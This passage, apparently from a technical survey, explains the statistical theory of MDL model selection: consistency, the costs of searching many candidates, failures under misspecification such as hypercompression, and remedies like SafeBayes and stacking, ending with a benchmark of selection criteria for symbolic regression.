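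Markov chains show why the code has to stay the same as the sample grows. In a Markov chain of order r, the probability of the next symbol depends on the previous r symbols, so a binary chain needs 2ʳ parameters. Suppose the code changed with the sample size n, giving codewords only to chains of order n − 1 whose parameters are all 0 or 1. One of these chains would reproduce the data exactly, so the method would always select it and would overfit however much data arrived.

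The guarantees are weaker when the list contains infinitely many families, such as the Markov chains of every order. Grünwald and Roos note that results for Bayesian codes typically hold for "almost all" distributions in each family. The exceptions are, roughly, a set of parameter values with total prior probability zero. A smooth prior on a coin's bias gives probability zero to any single value, including exactly ½, so these theorems allow a fair coin to be an exception.

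Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, prove that BIC eventually finds the correct order of a Markov chain, even with no upper limit on the orders considered. They also prove that the Bayesian and MDL estimators, which BIC is supposed to approximate, fail to find the true order of zero when the symbols are independent and equally likely, as with flips of a fair coin.

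A calculation with 1,000 fair tosses shows how this can happen. If exactly half are ones, the order-zero family takes 1,005.3 bits, because its code has to estimate the bias. A chain of order 30 has about a billion parameters, one for each possible run of 30 tosses. In a sample this small almost no run occurs twice, so the code has no earlier outcomes to use and gives each toss probability ½, for a total of 1,000 bits. BIC's penalty counts all billion parameters, including those for runs that never occur, and so adds more than five billion bits.

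Counting the bits needed to name the order only delays the failure. With Grünwald's simple code, which uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits to name item k of a list, order zero still gives the shortest description at 1,000 tosses, by about 5 bits. But the number of bits needed to learn the bias grows like ½ log₂ n, while the number needed to name a sufficiently high order grows much more slowly. At a billion tosses, the description using order 60 is about 3 bits shorter than the one using order zero. Possible remedies are to list the fair coin as a separate model with a short name, or to cap the order. Van Handel (2009), in *On the Minimal Penalty for Markov Order Estimation*, notes that the consistency proofs for MDL need a cap that grows about as fast as log n.

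The failure is a problem for anyone who wants to know which model is true, since a score should recognise pure noise. It does not harm prediction. The order-60 code gives each toss probability ½, which is exactly right, and it predicts better in total than the order-zero family, which has to learn that probability.

### How quickly the estimate improves

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, give a rate for two-part codes as well as a promise about the long run. They define an index of resolvability, which in the form given in Barron and Cover's correction to the paper is

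Rₙ(p) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)],

where p is the true distribution, q a candidate, L(q) the bits needed to state it, and D the KL divergence. The first term spreads the cost of stating q over the n observations, and the second is what q wastes on each. Barron and Cover prove that this index bounds the rate at which the selected distribution approaches the true one. They find that the method learns nearly as fast as one that knows from the start which family contains the truth.

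Suppose a fair coin takes 1 bit to state, and the true coin, which shows ones 70% of the time, takes 10. The fair coin wastes 0.119 bits per toss. It gives the smaller value of the bracket up to about 76 tosses, and the true coin does after that. At 1,000 tosses the index is 10/1,000, or 0.01 bits per toss. A simple but wrong model can therefore give the smaller value when there are few tosses, and it does so for longer if the true model takes more bits to state.

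The theorem has a condition that the rule of preferring short descriptions doesn't suggest. As Grünwald and Roos describe it, the code must give enough probability to distributions near the truth, and for some η below one the sum

Σ 2^(−η L(q))

must be finite. The Kraft inequality requires this only for η = 1, so the theorem asks for codewords slightly longer than necessary. Naming item k in 2 log₂ k + 1 bits satisfies the condition. A thriftier code, with lengths of about log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k, does not. Grünwald and Roos call it ironic that a newer and more general version of the theorem also works for any η below one but not for η = 1, the value closest to the MDL idea.

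In a 2007 blog post, *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*, Grünwald argues from Barron's theorems that inference based on codes that compress well for every distribution in the model must be consistent. The fair-coin failure doesn't contradict this, because the theorems guarantee that the estimated distribution approaches the true one, but not that the model producing it has the correct order. He contrasts MDL with Bayesian inference in models with infinitely many parameters, where some priors lead to the wrong distribution even with unlimited data. MDL rules those priors out because their codes fail to compress data from some distributions in the model.

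### The no-hypercompression inequality

Consistency theorems concern large samples, but a scientist with a fixed data set wants to know how often a false model will win by luck. There is a simple bound. Let p be the true distribution, and let q be a rival that someone wrote down before seeing the data. Let A be the set of all possible data sets that q encodes in at least K fewer bits than p does. For every x in A, q(x) is at least 2ᴷ times p(x), so

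P(A) = Σ p(x) ≤ 2⁻ᴷ Σ q(x) ≤ 2⁻ᴷ,

where both sums run over A. The last step holds because the probabilities that q assigns cannot add up to more than one.

This is the no-hypercompression inequality, which extends the earlier bound for random tosses to any true distribution. The bound doesn't depend on the sample size or the number of parameters in q, as long as q is a single code with a total probability of at most one. For an error rate of 5%, the rival needs a lead of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

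Grünwald and Roos point out that the inequality turns a difference in code length into a conservative significance test. The test remains valid even if researchers look at the results before deciding whether to collect more data, a common habit that invalidates ordinary tests. If a rival leads by 3 bits in one study and by 4 in the next, its total lead is 7 bits, and the chance of a lead that large over the true model is at most 1 in 128.

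The derivation assumes that p is one fully specified distribution. An established theory usually has parameters to fit, so its code spreads probability over many distributions. A rival may then lead by several bits just because the theory's code treats the true parameter value as unlikely. Grünwald and Roos describe how to construct, for a given rival, a code for the established theory that makes the bound hold for every parameter value. Standard codes don't generally have this property. If no candidate is true, even the best one may lack this protection, as the next section explains.

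### The cost of searching

The bound for one rival extends to M rivals by adding up their chances of success. The probability that at least one of them beats the truth by K bits is at most M × 2⁻ᴷ. Keeping this below an error rate α requires a lead of

K = log₂ M + log₂(1/α).

With a million candidates and an error rate of 5%, the required lead is log₂(1,000,000) + log₂(20), or about 24.3 bits. A 10-bit lead over an established theory would be impressive if only one candidate had been tried, since the chance of such a lead against a true theory is below one in a thousand, but it is no evidence when the candidate is the best of a million.

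Adding the chances can overstate the risk. If the million candidates are small variations on 50 formulas, variations on the same formula succeed or fail together, and the true requirement may be closer to 10 bits than 24.3. But it is difficult to work out how much the candidates overlap, and 24.3 bits is safe regardless of the overlap.

The candidates need not all face the same requirement. Suppose that candidate i has a name of L(i) bits, and that the names satisfy the Kraft inequality. The probability that any candidate leads by L(i) + K bits is then at most

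Σ 2^(−L(i) − K) ≤ 2⁻ᴷ.

A lead of 4.3 bits is enough after subtracting the length of the candidate's name, even if the list of candidates is infinite. A formula with a 12-bit name therefore needs a lead of 16.3 bits on the data, and one with a 40-bit name needs 44.3. Counting a model's description length both favors shorter models and corrects for the number of other models that might have won.

All this assumes that the list and the names existed before the data. If an AI system reads the data and then writes a single model, the list must include every model it could have written, because with different data it would have written a different one. If it can write any program of 100 characters in an alphabet of 64, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, and with names of equal length the program needs a lead of about 604 bits. Counting only the models that the system submitted would leave out almost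 all of those bits.

The charge can be much smaller if the system never sees the data. Suppose it submits one model at a time and learns only whether the latest one beat the best so far. If its program and random numbers are fixed, the answers determine which model it submits next. After 20 answers, that model is one of at most 2²⁰, about a million again, so it needs 24.3 bits. If each answer were a score with a thousand possible values, the model could need about 200 bits.

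With fresh data, the required lead no longer depends on how many models were tried earlier. A model chosen using old data is fixed before it is tested on the new data, so a lead of 4.3 bits on the new data alone is enough. If a thousand finalists are tested on the new data, the winner needs a lead of 14.3 bits. Avoiding new data collection here seems to me a mistake, because a small new sample can replace an argument about how many models an AI system might have written.

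### Finding the truth and predicting well

A method that eventually finds the true model may still predict less well than one that doesn't. AIC and BIC are the simplest example of this conflict. If a parameter raises the log-likelihood by 3 nats (natural-log units, about 1.44 bits each), it stays in the model under AIC at any sample size, because the AIC penalty is 1 nat per parameter. The BIC penalty is ½ ln n per parameter, which is 2.3 nats for 100 observations and 4.6 for 10,000. Under BIC, the parameter therefore stays in the model when there are fewer than about 400 observations and drops out when there are more.

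A 3-nat improvement in fit reflects a smaller effect in a larger sample. It corresponds to about 62 ones in 100 tosses, but about 5,122 ones in 10,000 tosses, or 51.2%. If an effect is real and stays the same size, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to n and soon exceeds BIC's penalty.

AIC is not consistent because it retains the extra parameter in about 16% of large samples even when that parameter is useless, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that rate. Under BIC, which is consistent, the rate falls from about 3% with 100 observations to 0.2% with 10,000.

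The ranking of AIC and BIC can reverse when the goal is prediction. Fitting one parameter to 10,000 tosses adds an expected loss of about 0.00005 nats to the next forecast, because the estimate is slightly off. If the coin's bias is really 51.2%, treating it as fair adds about 0.0003 nats, six times as much. AIC therefore predicts better when there is a real effect too small for BIC to detect. If the coin is exactly fair, leaving the parameter out adds no loss, so BIC predicts better.

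According to Grünwald and Roos, the four classical MDL codes and Bayesian model selection behave like BIC in this respect when samples are large. The usual forms of cross-validation, which leave out a fixed number of observations or divide the data into a fixed number of parts, behave like AIC. When the number of candidates is finite, predictions from the model AIC selects approach the best possible predictions faster than those from the model BIC selects, by a factor of order log n.

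No method has both advantages in full. Grünwald and Roos cite Yang's 2005 theorem that every consistent method must predict slightly worse than the best possible in some situations. Averaging the models' predictions instead of selecting one model doesn't avoid the problem. The reason is roughly that a consistent method must almost always reject a useless parameter in large samples. With n observations, an effect of size c/√n is too small to distinguish reliably from zero, so the method rejects that too. The resulting loss is proportional to c²/n, and c can be any fixed number, so no fixed multiple of 1/n bounds the worst-case loss.

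A penalty larger than AIC's can be consistent even if it grows only like log log n, provided that the order of the Markov chain has a known upper limit. Van Handel proves that this growth is also enough when the limit rises like log n, but his paper leaves open whether it is enough with no limit. In very large samples, such a penalty misses fewer real effects than a larger one would. The theorem offers little practical guidance, because his proof requires a constant of about a million, which he regards as probably far too high.

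### The catch-up phenomenon and the switch distribution

Code lengths can also be a poor guide to which model currently predicts better, because they add up losses from the first observation onwards. Suppose a complex model predicts worse than a simple one for the first 10,000 observations and falls 1,000 bits behind. After that it has learned its parameters and saves 0.02 bits per observation, so it needs another 50,000 observations to catch up. Throughout that time the simple model has the shorter code, although the complex one makes better forecasts. Researchers call this the catch-up phenomenon.

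Grünwald and Roos describe a remedy that van Erven and colleagues introduced in 2007, the switch distribution. It gives the complex model a code that predicts with the simple model at first and changes over at observation i:

p(x) = Σ π(i) · p₀(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · p₁(xᵢ, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here p₀ is the simple model's code, p₁ is the complex model's, and π is a prior on the time of the change. The complex model learns from the early data but isn't used to predict them. With π(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)), specifying a change at observation 10,000 takes about 27 bits. In the example, these 27 bits replace a deficit of 1,000 bits, so the complex model moves ahead after about 1,300 further observations instead of 50,000.

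Selection with the switch distribution is consistent, and its predictions fall short of the best possible by only a factor of order log log n. Yang's theorem still applies, but at a million observations log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6, so the compromise can be a good one. For infinitely many models, the proofs show good prediction only in total over the whole sequence and leave open how good the forecast is at any particular sample size.

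The switch distribution also changes what the score measures, because part of the complex model's code length now comes from the simple model's forecasts. That is reasonable for choosing which model to use from now on, but less so for measuring how briefly the complex model alone explains the data.

### Causal models that fit equally well

Every consistency theorem relies on the wrong models using more bits than necessary to encode the data or having unnecessary parameters, but some wrong causal models do neither. If A influences B and B influences C, then A and C are independent once B is known. The same is true if the influence runs from C through B to A, or if B influences both A and C. These three structures can produce exactly the same distributions of observations, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. Data can rule out a fourth structure, in which A and C both influence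 B, because it generally makes A and C dependent once B is known.

Some scores correctly give equal values to all structures that imply the same independences. Grünwald and Roos list a common Bayesian score and a newer one called quotient NML among them. Factorized NML, which applies a separate NML code to each variable for each combination of its causes' values, doesn't. For example, if A is 1 in half of 1,000 pairs of binary values and B is 1 in 10% of them, factorized NML makes "B causes A" about 0.7 bits shorter than "A causes B", whatever the relation between A and B. This difference comes entirely from the code and stays about the same as the sample grows.

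Researchers in algorithmic causal inference, among them Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, reply that the code for the model can contain real evidence about causes. They assume that nature sets the distribution of a cause independently of the mechanism that turns it into an effect, so that knowing one doesn't help to describe the other. If so, describing the cause first and the mechanism second should take no more bits than the reverse:

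K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect)),

where K is the length of the shortest program, up to a constant.

The example of altitude and temperature makes the idea plausible. Air cools by roughly 6.5 degrees per kilometre of altitude, and about the same rule works in Switzerland and the Netherlands. A rule for guessing altitude from temperature would have to differ between the two countries, because a cold reading probably comes from a mountain in Switzerland but from a cold day in the Netherlands. A description that starts from temperature therefore has to repeat information about the terrain.

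The assumption can fail. For example, an animal's eye evolved to suit the light that reaches it, so the mechanism contains information about the distribution of its cause. Even where the assumption holds, it may not distinguish the two directions, as in the earlier example of a linear relation with normally distributed noise. K also can't be computed, so any practical version must use a particular code, and a lead of a few bits may again reflect the choice of code.

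The other reply is to do an experiment, after which compression works well. Suppose that A and B each equal 1 half the time and agree in 90% of cases. Passive observations take 1.47 bits per pair to encode whether A causes B or B causes A. An experimenter then sets A to 1. If A causes B, B should equal 1 90% of the time, but if B causes A, B should still equal 1 half the time. When the first model is true, it encodes the results in an average of 0.53 fewer bits per trial than the second, and about nine trials give it an expected lead of more than 4.3 bits. If B does not respond, the experimenter still has to set B and watch A, because a hidden common cause could have produced the original agreement without either one affecting the other.

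## What happens when every candidate model is wrong

Most scientific models leave something out. A model of hospital admissions may ignore the weather, and a regression may get the average right but treat every measurement as equally noisy. The consistency theorems don't apply to such cases, because none of the candidate models is true.

On Rissanen's view, there are only models and data, so a code length still has a meaning when every candidate model is wrong. A model that encodes 1,000 observations in 600 bits does so whatever process produced them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that this view also gives Bayesians a way to interpret a high probability for a model that everyone knows is false. On the MDL reading, the high probability means that the model helps to compress the data.

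In simple cases, compression favors the candidate closest to the truth even when every candidate is wrong. Suppose a coin lands on 1 in 60% of tosses, and the only two candidate models give 1 a probability of 0.2 and 0.8. The second is closer to the truth in KL divergence. It uses 2 fewer bits than the first to encode each 1 and 2 more to encode each 0, so it saves an average of 0.4 bits per toss and eventually produces the shorter total code.

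Finding the closest model can take more data than finding a true one. After 50 tosses of the 60% coin, the 0.2 candidate does at least as well as the 0.8 candidate in about 10% of samples. If the true bias were 0.8, that would happen in fewer than one sample in 10,000.

A large lead is also weaker evidence that one candidate is better than the other. If the coin is fair, the two candidates are equally wrong, yet after 10,000 tosses one leads by more than 4.3 bits in about 98% of samples and by at least 200 bits in about a third. The no-hypercompression inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits how often a rival can beat the true distribution, and neither candidate is true. Grünwald and van Ommen mention a conjecture by the biologist Ziheng Yang that the same effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

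### A list on which MDL never recovers

When the list of candidate models is infinite, MDL can keep choosing badly no matter how much data arrives. Grünwald and Langford (2007) prove this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, using the problem of predicting a label, 0 or 1, from infinitely many binary features. Each candidate classifier uses the value of one feature as its prediction. In one version, one classifier is wrong on 20% of examples and all the others are wrong on 35%.

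The bad classifiers all make their errors on the same 70% of examples, the hard ones. On these, each is wrong half the time, independently of the others, and on the remaining 30% they are always right. The probability model attached to each classifier doesn't capture this pattern, because it assumes the same error rate on every example.

The MDL score adds the bits needed to name a classifier to the bits needed to specify which labels it gets wrong. With 10,000 examples, the good classifier makes about 2,000 errors, which take about 7,213 bits to specify. A bad classifier guesses at random on the 7,000 hard examples, and if every guess is right, it has no errors to specify. The chance of that is one in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰, but there are infinitely many such classifiers, so one that guesses every label right turns up after roughly 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ tries. Naming it takes about 7,026 bits under one of the codes that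 Grünwald and Langford consider. MDL therefore selects it over the good classifier by almost 190 bits, and the expected margin grows by about 22 bits with every 1,000 further examples.

The classifier that did well by chance stops doing well when new examples arrive, and another that has done well by chance so far replaces it. The current choice is always wrong on 35% of new examples.

This is surprising because counting the length of a name is supposed to correct for searching through many candidates. Here we count the lucky classifier's full 7,026 bits, and it still wins. It wins because the good classifier wastes bits by treating easy examples as uncertain, even though their features reveal the labels. The true distribution would encode the labels in about 5,050 bits, so no classifier has beaten it by luck. Counting the name's length protects a true model from lucky competitors, but not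 the best of several wrong models.

When the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, MDL can select one that is wrong almost 36.1% of the time, the largest gap the construction allows. When the best is wrong 1% of the time, MDL's choice can be wrong about 4% of the time. Full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers, can also do worse than the best one, but the proven gap is smaller, with an error rate of up to 25.9% when the best classifier's is 20%. Grünwald and Langford suspect that the true gap is as large as MDL's, and the 2004 version of their paper stated that it was.

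Longer names reduce the failure but don't eliminate it. The construction uses a code in which naming item k takes little more than log₂ k bits. With the 2 log₂ k + 1 code from the previous section, the failure disappears in the 20% case, but when the best error rate is 1%, the method can still end up with about 2%. No matter what fixed number the name lengths are multiplied by, the method still fails on some problems with small enough error rates.

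A different way of combining fit and simplicity does work. It chooses the classifier that minimises

ê + √((ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m),

where ê is the error rate on the sample, P the prior probability of the classifier and m the number of examples. This is an upper bound on the true error rate, known as the Occam's razor bound. In the example it gives about 0.22 for the good classifier and 0.49 for the lucky one. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule eventually does as well as the best classifier on any such problem. It has the same preference for short names as MDL, but it measures fit in errors, which are what the user cares about here, and so it isn't a code length.

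Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem, but they defend the probability model as standard. When they described the classifiers to three Bayesians and asked how they would set up the inference, all three proposed the model that fails.

### Regression with points that fit too well

A more ordinary problem shows similar behaviour. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated linear regressions that could use the first p of 50 variables, for any p from 0 to 50. Every candidate assumed normally distributed noise with the same variance for all observations.

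In the simulated data, a coin toss decided the type of each observation. In about half the observations, the variables took random values, and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise with variance 1/20. In the rest, all the variables and the outcome were exactly zero, so these points lie exactly on the true line. The best candidate uses four variables and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two types of observation.

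Bayesian selection, which amounts to choosing the shortest Bayesian code, instead picked models with far too many variables. In a version that fitted polynomials, the selected model had about 50 terms after 50 observations. Up to about 100 observations, the squared error of the Bayesian predictions was around three times that of the best model. Selection settled on four variables only after about 150 observations, and it took longer with 100 variables to choose from. When the noise really was constant, Bayesian selection did very well, and extra variables made no difference.

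The failure occurs even when the easy points aren't exactly zero, though it was milder when their spread was a fifth of that of the others. It was also milder when only a quarter of the points were easy. With coefficients ten times as large, selection recovered soon after 50 observations. One prior recommended in the statistical literature seemed to fix the problem, but the failure returned when easy points made up three quarters of the data, with errors about twenty times as large.

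The usual alternatives also had trouble. AIC did about as badly as Bayesian selection and recovered less well. BIC and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the four-variable model, while leave-one-out cross-validation often kept choosing larger ones. With all of these methods, the prediction error rose before it fell. Replacing a code length with cross-validation therefore does not guarantee a better choice in a small sample.

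### Why a mixture can beat its best member

A Bayesian code predicts with a weighted average of distributions, and the average may be unlike any of them. For example, suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. Each uses 1.32 bits per toss on average to encode tosses of a fair coin. An equal mixture of the two gives each outcome probability ½, so it uses only 1 bit per toss.

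That mixture is better than either coin in every sense, but Grünwald and Langford give an example of a mixture that compresses better but gives worse answers. On each example, one of three classifiers, chosen at random, is right, and a single coin toss decides whether the other two are both right or both wrong. Each classifier is therefore wrong on a third of examples, and encoding the labels with any one of them alone takes 0.92 bits per label.

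The best mixture gives the three models equal weight and needs only 0.79 bits per label. When all three agree, it assigns probability 1 to the correct label. They disagree on half of all examples, and the mixture then predicts the majority's label, which is always wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than tossing a coin. It still compresses well because it assigns probability 1 only to correct labels, and log loss rewards that heavily.

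In the regression, uncertainty about the coefficients has the same effect. At an easy point all the variables are zero, so the coefficients don't matter and the prediction is narrow. At other points the uncertainty widens it. The mixture's noise level therefore varies from point to point, which is not true of any single candidate. Halving the standard deviation of a prediction centred on an easy point saves one bit there. Together these savings outweigh the extra bits used on noisy points, where the fitted line is wrong.

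Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 observations, the Bayesian code was more than 43 bits shorter than the best single candidate's code. If that candidate were true, the chance of a gap this large would be below one in a trillion.

This weakens Rissanen's defence. The code length is still an accurate count of bits, but some of the saving comes from combining distributions and can't be credited to any model that a scientist could write down. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that these code lengths don't measure how much the model alone compresses the data. They extend the criticism to NML, whose code lengths are almost the same as the Bayesian ones. Grünwald and Roos, who generally advocate MDL, also accept that unmodified MDL can do worse than necessary when all the models are wrong.

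Bayesian prediction needs no correction if the only aim is low log loss. Andrew Barron proved that its total log loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most a small amount, whether or not any candidate is true. For regressions like these, the excess grows only like log n. Problems arise when someone uses the code length for another purpose, such as choosing variables or minimising squared error.

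### When MDL still finds the closest model

For independent data, MDL reliably finds the KL-closest candidate in the long run in three main situations. The simplest is a finite list of fully specified distributions, such as the two coins. Another is a set of models of limited flexibility, such as a finite number of ordinary parametric families. For classifiers, the corresponding requirement is a finite VC dimension, which means that above some sample size the classifiers cannot produce every possible labelling of the examples.

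The third situation is a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members, so a mixture has no advantage over the members. Jonathan Li proved that two-part MDL approaches the closest distribution in such sets, given suitable code lengths. But adding all the mixtures to a list of candidates can change which distribution is closest, as it does with the three classifiers, and the new one may be worse for the intended purpose.

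MDL can fail for a while even when the list of candidates is finite. Suppose the classification problem has a finite number of bad classifiers, all with names of equal length. A rough calculation suggests that MDL keeps choosing a bad one until there are about twice as many examples as bits in a name. With a million classifiers, whose names take 20 bits, the failure ends after about 40 examples. With all possible programs of 100 characters, whose names take 600 bits, it could last for more than 1,200. The guesses of real programs are not independent, so the second figure illustrates the risk but doesn't predict how long the failure would last.

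The regression failure is also temporary, because the number of variables is finite. Grünwald and van Ommen's results suggest that the failure would be permanent with infinitely many variables, but they have not proved this.

The model closest in KL divergence also has to be the one the user wants. In linear regression with normal noise, the closest model has the lowest squared error of any candidate and correctly predicts how large that error will be. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, it is the classifier with the lowest error rate. In both cases the right model was among the candidates and would have served its purpose well, but comparing code lengths selected a different one.

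### Tempering the data

One remedy is to give the data less weight. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. In a two-part code, this means minimising

L(H) + η L(D | H).

At η = 1 this is ordinary MDL. At η = ½, each bit saved on the data offsets only half a bit of hypothesis length, so a complicated model is less likely to be selected because it happened to fit the data well.

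The difficulty is choosing η. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012:

1. Take a set of learning rates. In the main experiments there were 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the observations in order, using the earlier ones to calculate tempered weights for the candidate distributions.
3. Score each new observation by the weighted average of the candidates' separate log losses. Don't use the log loss of their mixture.
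4. Add up the scores and keep the learning rate with the lowest total.

The third step removes the reward for hypercompression. When the coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 have equal weight and are used to predict a fair coin, their separate losses average 1.32 bits per toss, although their mixture loses only 1 bit. The score is good only if most of the weight is on candidates that predict well individually.

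In the regression with easy points, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate η near 0.4. It found the four-variable model quickly, though it needed about twice as many observations as when the noise was constant, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayes. Marginal likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation with log loss both failed to choose a good η because they reward the mixture. Leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error worked, though it had done poorly at choosing the number of variables directly.

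A tempered score isn't a code length as it stands. With η = ½, each outcome of a fair toss would take half a bit, and 2^(−½) + 2^(−½) is about 1.41, which breaks the Kraft inequality. For a two-part code there is a simple repair. Dividing the whole score by η leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

L(H)/η + L(D | H),

which is a valid code whose names are longer than they need to be. The SafeBayes total for a fixed learning rate is also a valid code length, though a wasteful one, since the average of the separate losses is never smaller than the loss of the mixture. So tempering can be kept within MDL, at the price of giving up the shortest available code.

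Another drawback of SafeBayes is that the learning rate it chooses depends on the order of the data, even when the data have no natural order. Its main theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two candidates give the same outcome, and normal distributions violate this assumption. No single learning rate is safe for every problem either, because tempering a two-part code has the same effect as multiplying the lengths of the models' names by a constant, and Grünwald and Langford's construction can defeat any constant. Tempering also doesn't correct a model's wrong description of the noise.

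The evidence from real data is mixed. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, De Heide and colleagues (2019) applied tempered regression to weather and air pollution data and report examples where it predicted substantially better than standard Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen cite an earlier thesis by L. Jansen, in which standard Bayes did somewhat better than a related method on most of the real data sets it tested. They don't consider that a proper test, because the related method also did poorly on their simulated data. These results show that tempering can matter outside simulations, but they don't show how often it does.

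Statisticians are working on other ways to weaken the influence of a wrong likelihood. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several alongside SafeBayes, including replacing log loss with other measures of fit, using only selected summaries of the data, and "coarsening", which requires only that the model come close to the observed data. Each adds a setting that the user can use to influence the ranking.

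### Changing the noise model

A more direct remedy is to correct the assumption that caused the trouble. In the regression, one could let the noise variance take two values or depend on the variables. In the classification problem, one could add to the list a rule that accepts the answer of the first 20 bad classifiers when they agree and otherwise uses the good classifier. Encoding the labels of 10,000 examples with this rule would take about 5,050 bits, plus a modest number to state the rule. That is almost 2,000 bits fewer than the lucky classifier needs, and the rule would be wrong on only 14% of new examples.

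The corrected model therefore scores much better under MDL once someone proposes it. This counts in favour of compression, because the improvement in score measures how much there was to gain from a better account of the noise.

The drawback is a larger set of models, which need more bits to describe and more data to fit. Decision trees, which sort examples into groups by a series of questions, often have a separate error rate for each group. With enough groups they can represent almost any pattern of noise, but each group then contains few examples. Grünwald and Langford doubt that modellers can usually list all the ways noise might vary. That seems too pessimistic for a field whose researchers know their instruments well.

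### Stacking and predictive checks

Stacking gives up on choosing a single model and looks for the combination that predicts best. It takes from leave-one-out cross-validation the probability pₖ(xᵢ) that model k gives to observation i, and chooses non-negative weights wₖ, adding up to one, that maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(xᵢ).

For the coin that shows ones 60% of the time, Bayesian weights eventually concentrate on the 0.8 candidate, which needs 1.12 bits per toss. Stacking gives that candidate a weight of about two thirds and the 0.2 candidate about one third. The combination predicts a one with probability 0.6 and needs 0.97 bits per toss, the least possible.

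The weights measure how useful each model is alongside the others, not how likely it is to be true. Two good models that make the same predictions can split their combined weight in any proportion, so a low weight isn't a reason to reject a theory. Stacking also has the problem shown by the three classifiers. With log loss, it would give them equal weights and be wrong half the time, so the weights should be chosen using the loss that matters to the user. Even then, stacking produces a weighted average of rival theories, which isn't much of an explanation.

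All these methods compare models with each other, so they can produce a ranking even when every model is bad. A posterior predictive check tests a model on its own, by fitting it, simulating new data sets from it, and seeing whether they resemble the real one in some chosen respect. In the regression with 100 observations, about 50 would lie exactly on the true line, but data simulated from the best four-variable model would have only about one point within a hundredth of a standard deviation of that line. This difference would show that the noise assumption is wrong.

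The main weakness of a predictive check is that someone has to think of the right feature to compare. Checking the average outcome would not have revealed any problem here. Predictive checks also use the same data for fitting and testing, which can hide a poor fit, and they don't show which model to try next.

SafeBayes suggests a more automatic check. The difference between the average loss of the separate candidates and the loss of their mixture should become small as data accumulate. Grünwald and van Ommen prove, under simplified conditions, that a Bayesian who trusts the model should expect the total difference to grow very slowly. For the fair coin and its two wrong candidates, it should grow roughly like √n. A large total is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the models, even if nobody knows what to look for. Grünwald and van Ommen still hold that a model that fails badly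 often needs replacing, but they point out that many useful models are obviously wrong in some respect, so rejecting every model that fails a check would leave little to work with.

### How likely this is for models proposed by AI

A permanent failure of the kind Grünwald and Langford prove possible seems unlikely in practice. It requires an endless supply of candidates whose errors are independent and whose names are almost as short as possible. It also requires that nobody notices some examples are much easier than others.

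A temporary failure is much more plausible. Regression and formula search commonly assume constant noise by default. Data sets often combine precise and noisy measurements, and a dose-response study may include controls with no dose and no response, which closely resemble the easy points. An AI system adds many more variables and formulas to choose from, and this prolonged the failure in the simulations. The risk is greatest when a system uses a few hundred observations to choose among very many models and looks for weak effects. With thousands of observations, a short list of models and strong effects, MDL will usually find the closest candidate even if its noise model is crude.

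Evaluators can therefore take some simple precautions. They can score the fitted model's own predictions alongside the Bayesian code length, and look more closely if the mixture does much better. Such a disagreement doesn't settle which score is right, because De Rooij and Grünwald's results for count data show that scores based on fitted parameters can have their own biases. Evaluators can also compare the leading models on held-out data using the loss that matters, and run a predictive check on the winner's noise.

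AI systems could also help with the remedy if the search lets them change the noise model, because proposing a different one is as easy for them as proposing another formula. A system that can change only the formula for the average will keep adding terms to make up for the wrong noise model, and with a small sample those terms may shorten the code length.

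## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can test how well a score works on a small, noisy data set by choosing a formula, generating data from it, adding noise, and checking where the score ranks that formula among the alternatives.

### Seven formulas and their overfitted rivals

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, planted seven formulas that often serve as tests in the field. One of them is

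y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

with five more variables in the data that have no effect. For each formula they generated 100 observations and added normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the outcomes.

They made each rival by replacing a randomly chosen part of the true formula with a random expression and fitting the new formula's parameters to the data. They kept a rival only if it fitted the data better than the true formula did, and repeated this until each true formula had 100 rivals. The criteria therefore had to distinguish the true formula from rivals that had fitted some of the noise.

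The table gives the position of the true formula in each ranking, where 1 would be perfect. MDL here means the formula score of Bartlett and colleagues, and AICc is a version of AIC with a larger penalty in small samples.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.14 |
| BIC | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 6.00 |
| AICc | 11 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 7.42 |
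| AIC | 13 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 8.85 |
| Training error | 77 | 86 | 91 | 77 | 26 | 21 | 54 | 61.71 |

Any penalty for complexity is clearly much better than none. The case for MDL over BIC is weaker. MDL gives the true formula a better mean rank, but BIC ranks it higher in four of the seven cases and has the better median rank (5, against 6 for MDL). Seven data sets at a single noise level can't separate two criteria this close.

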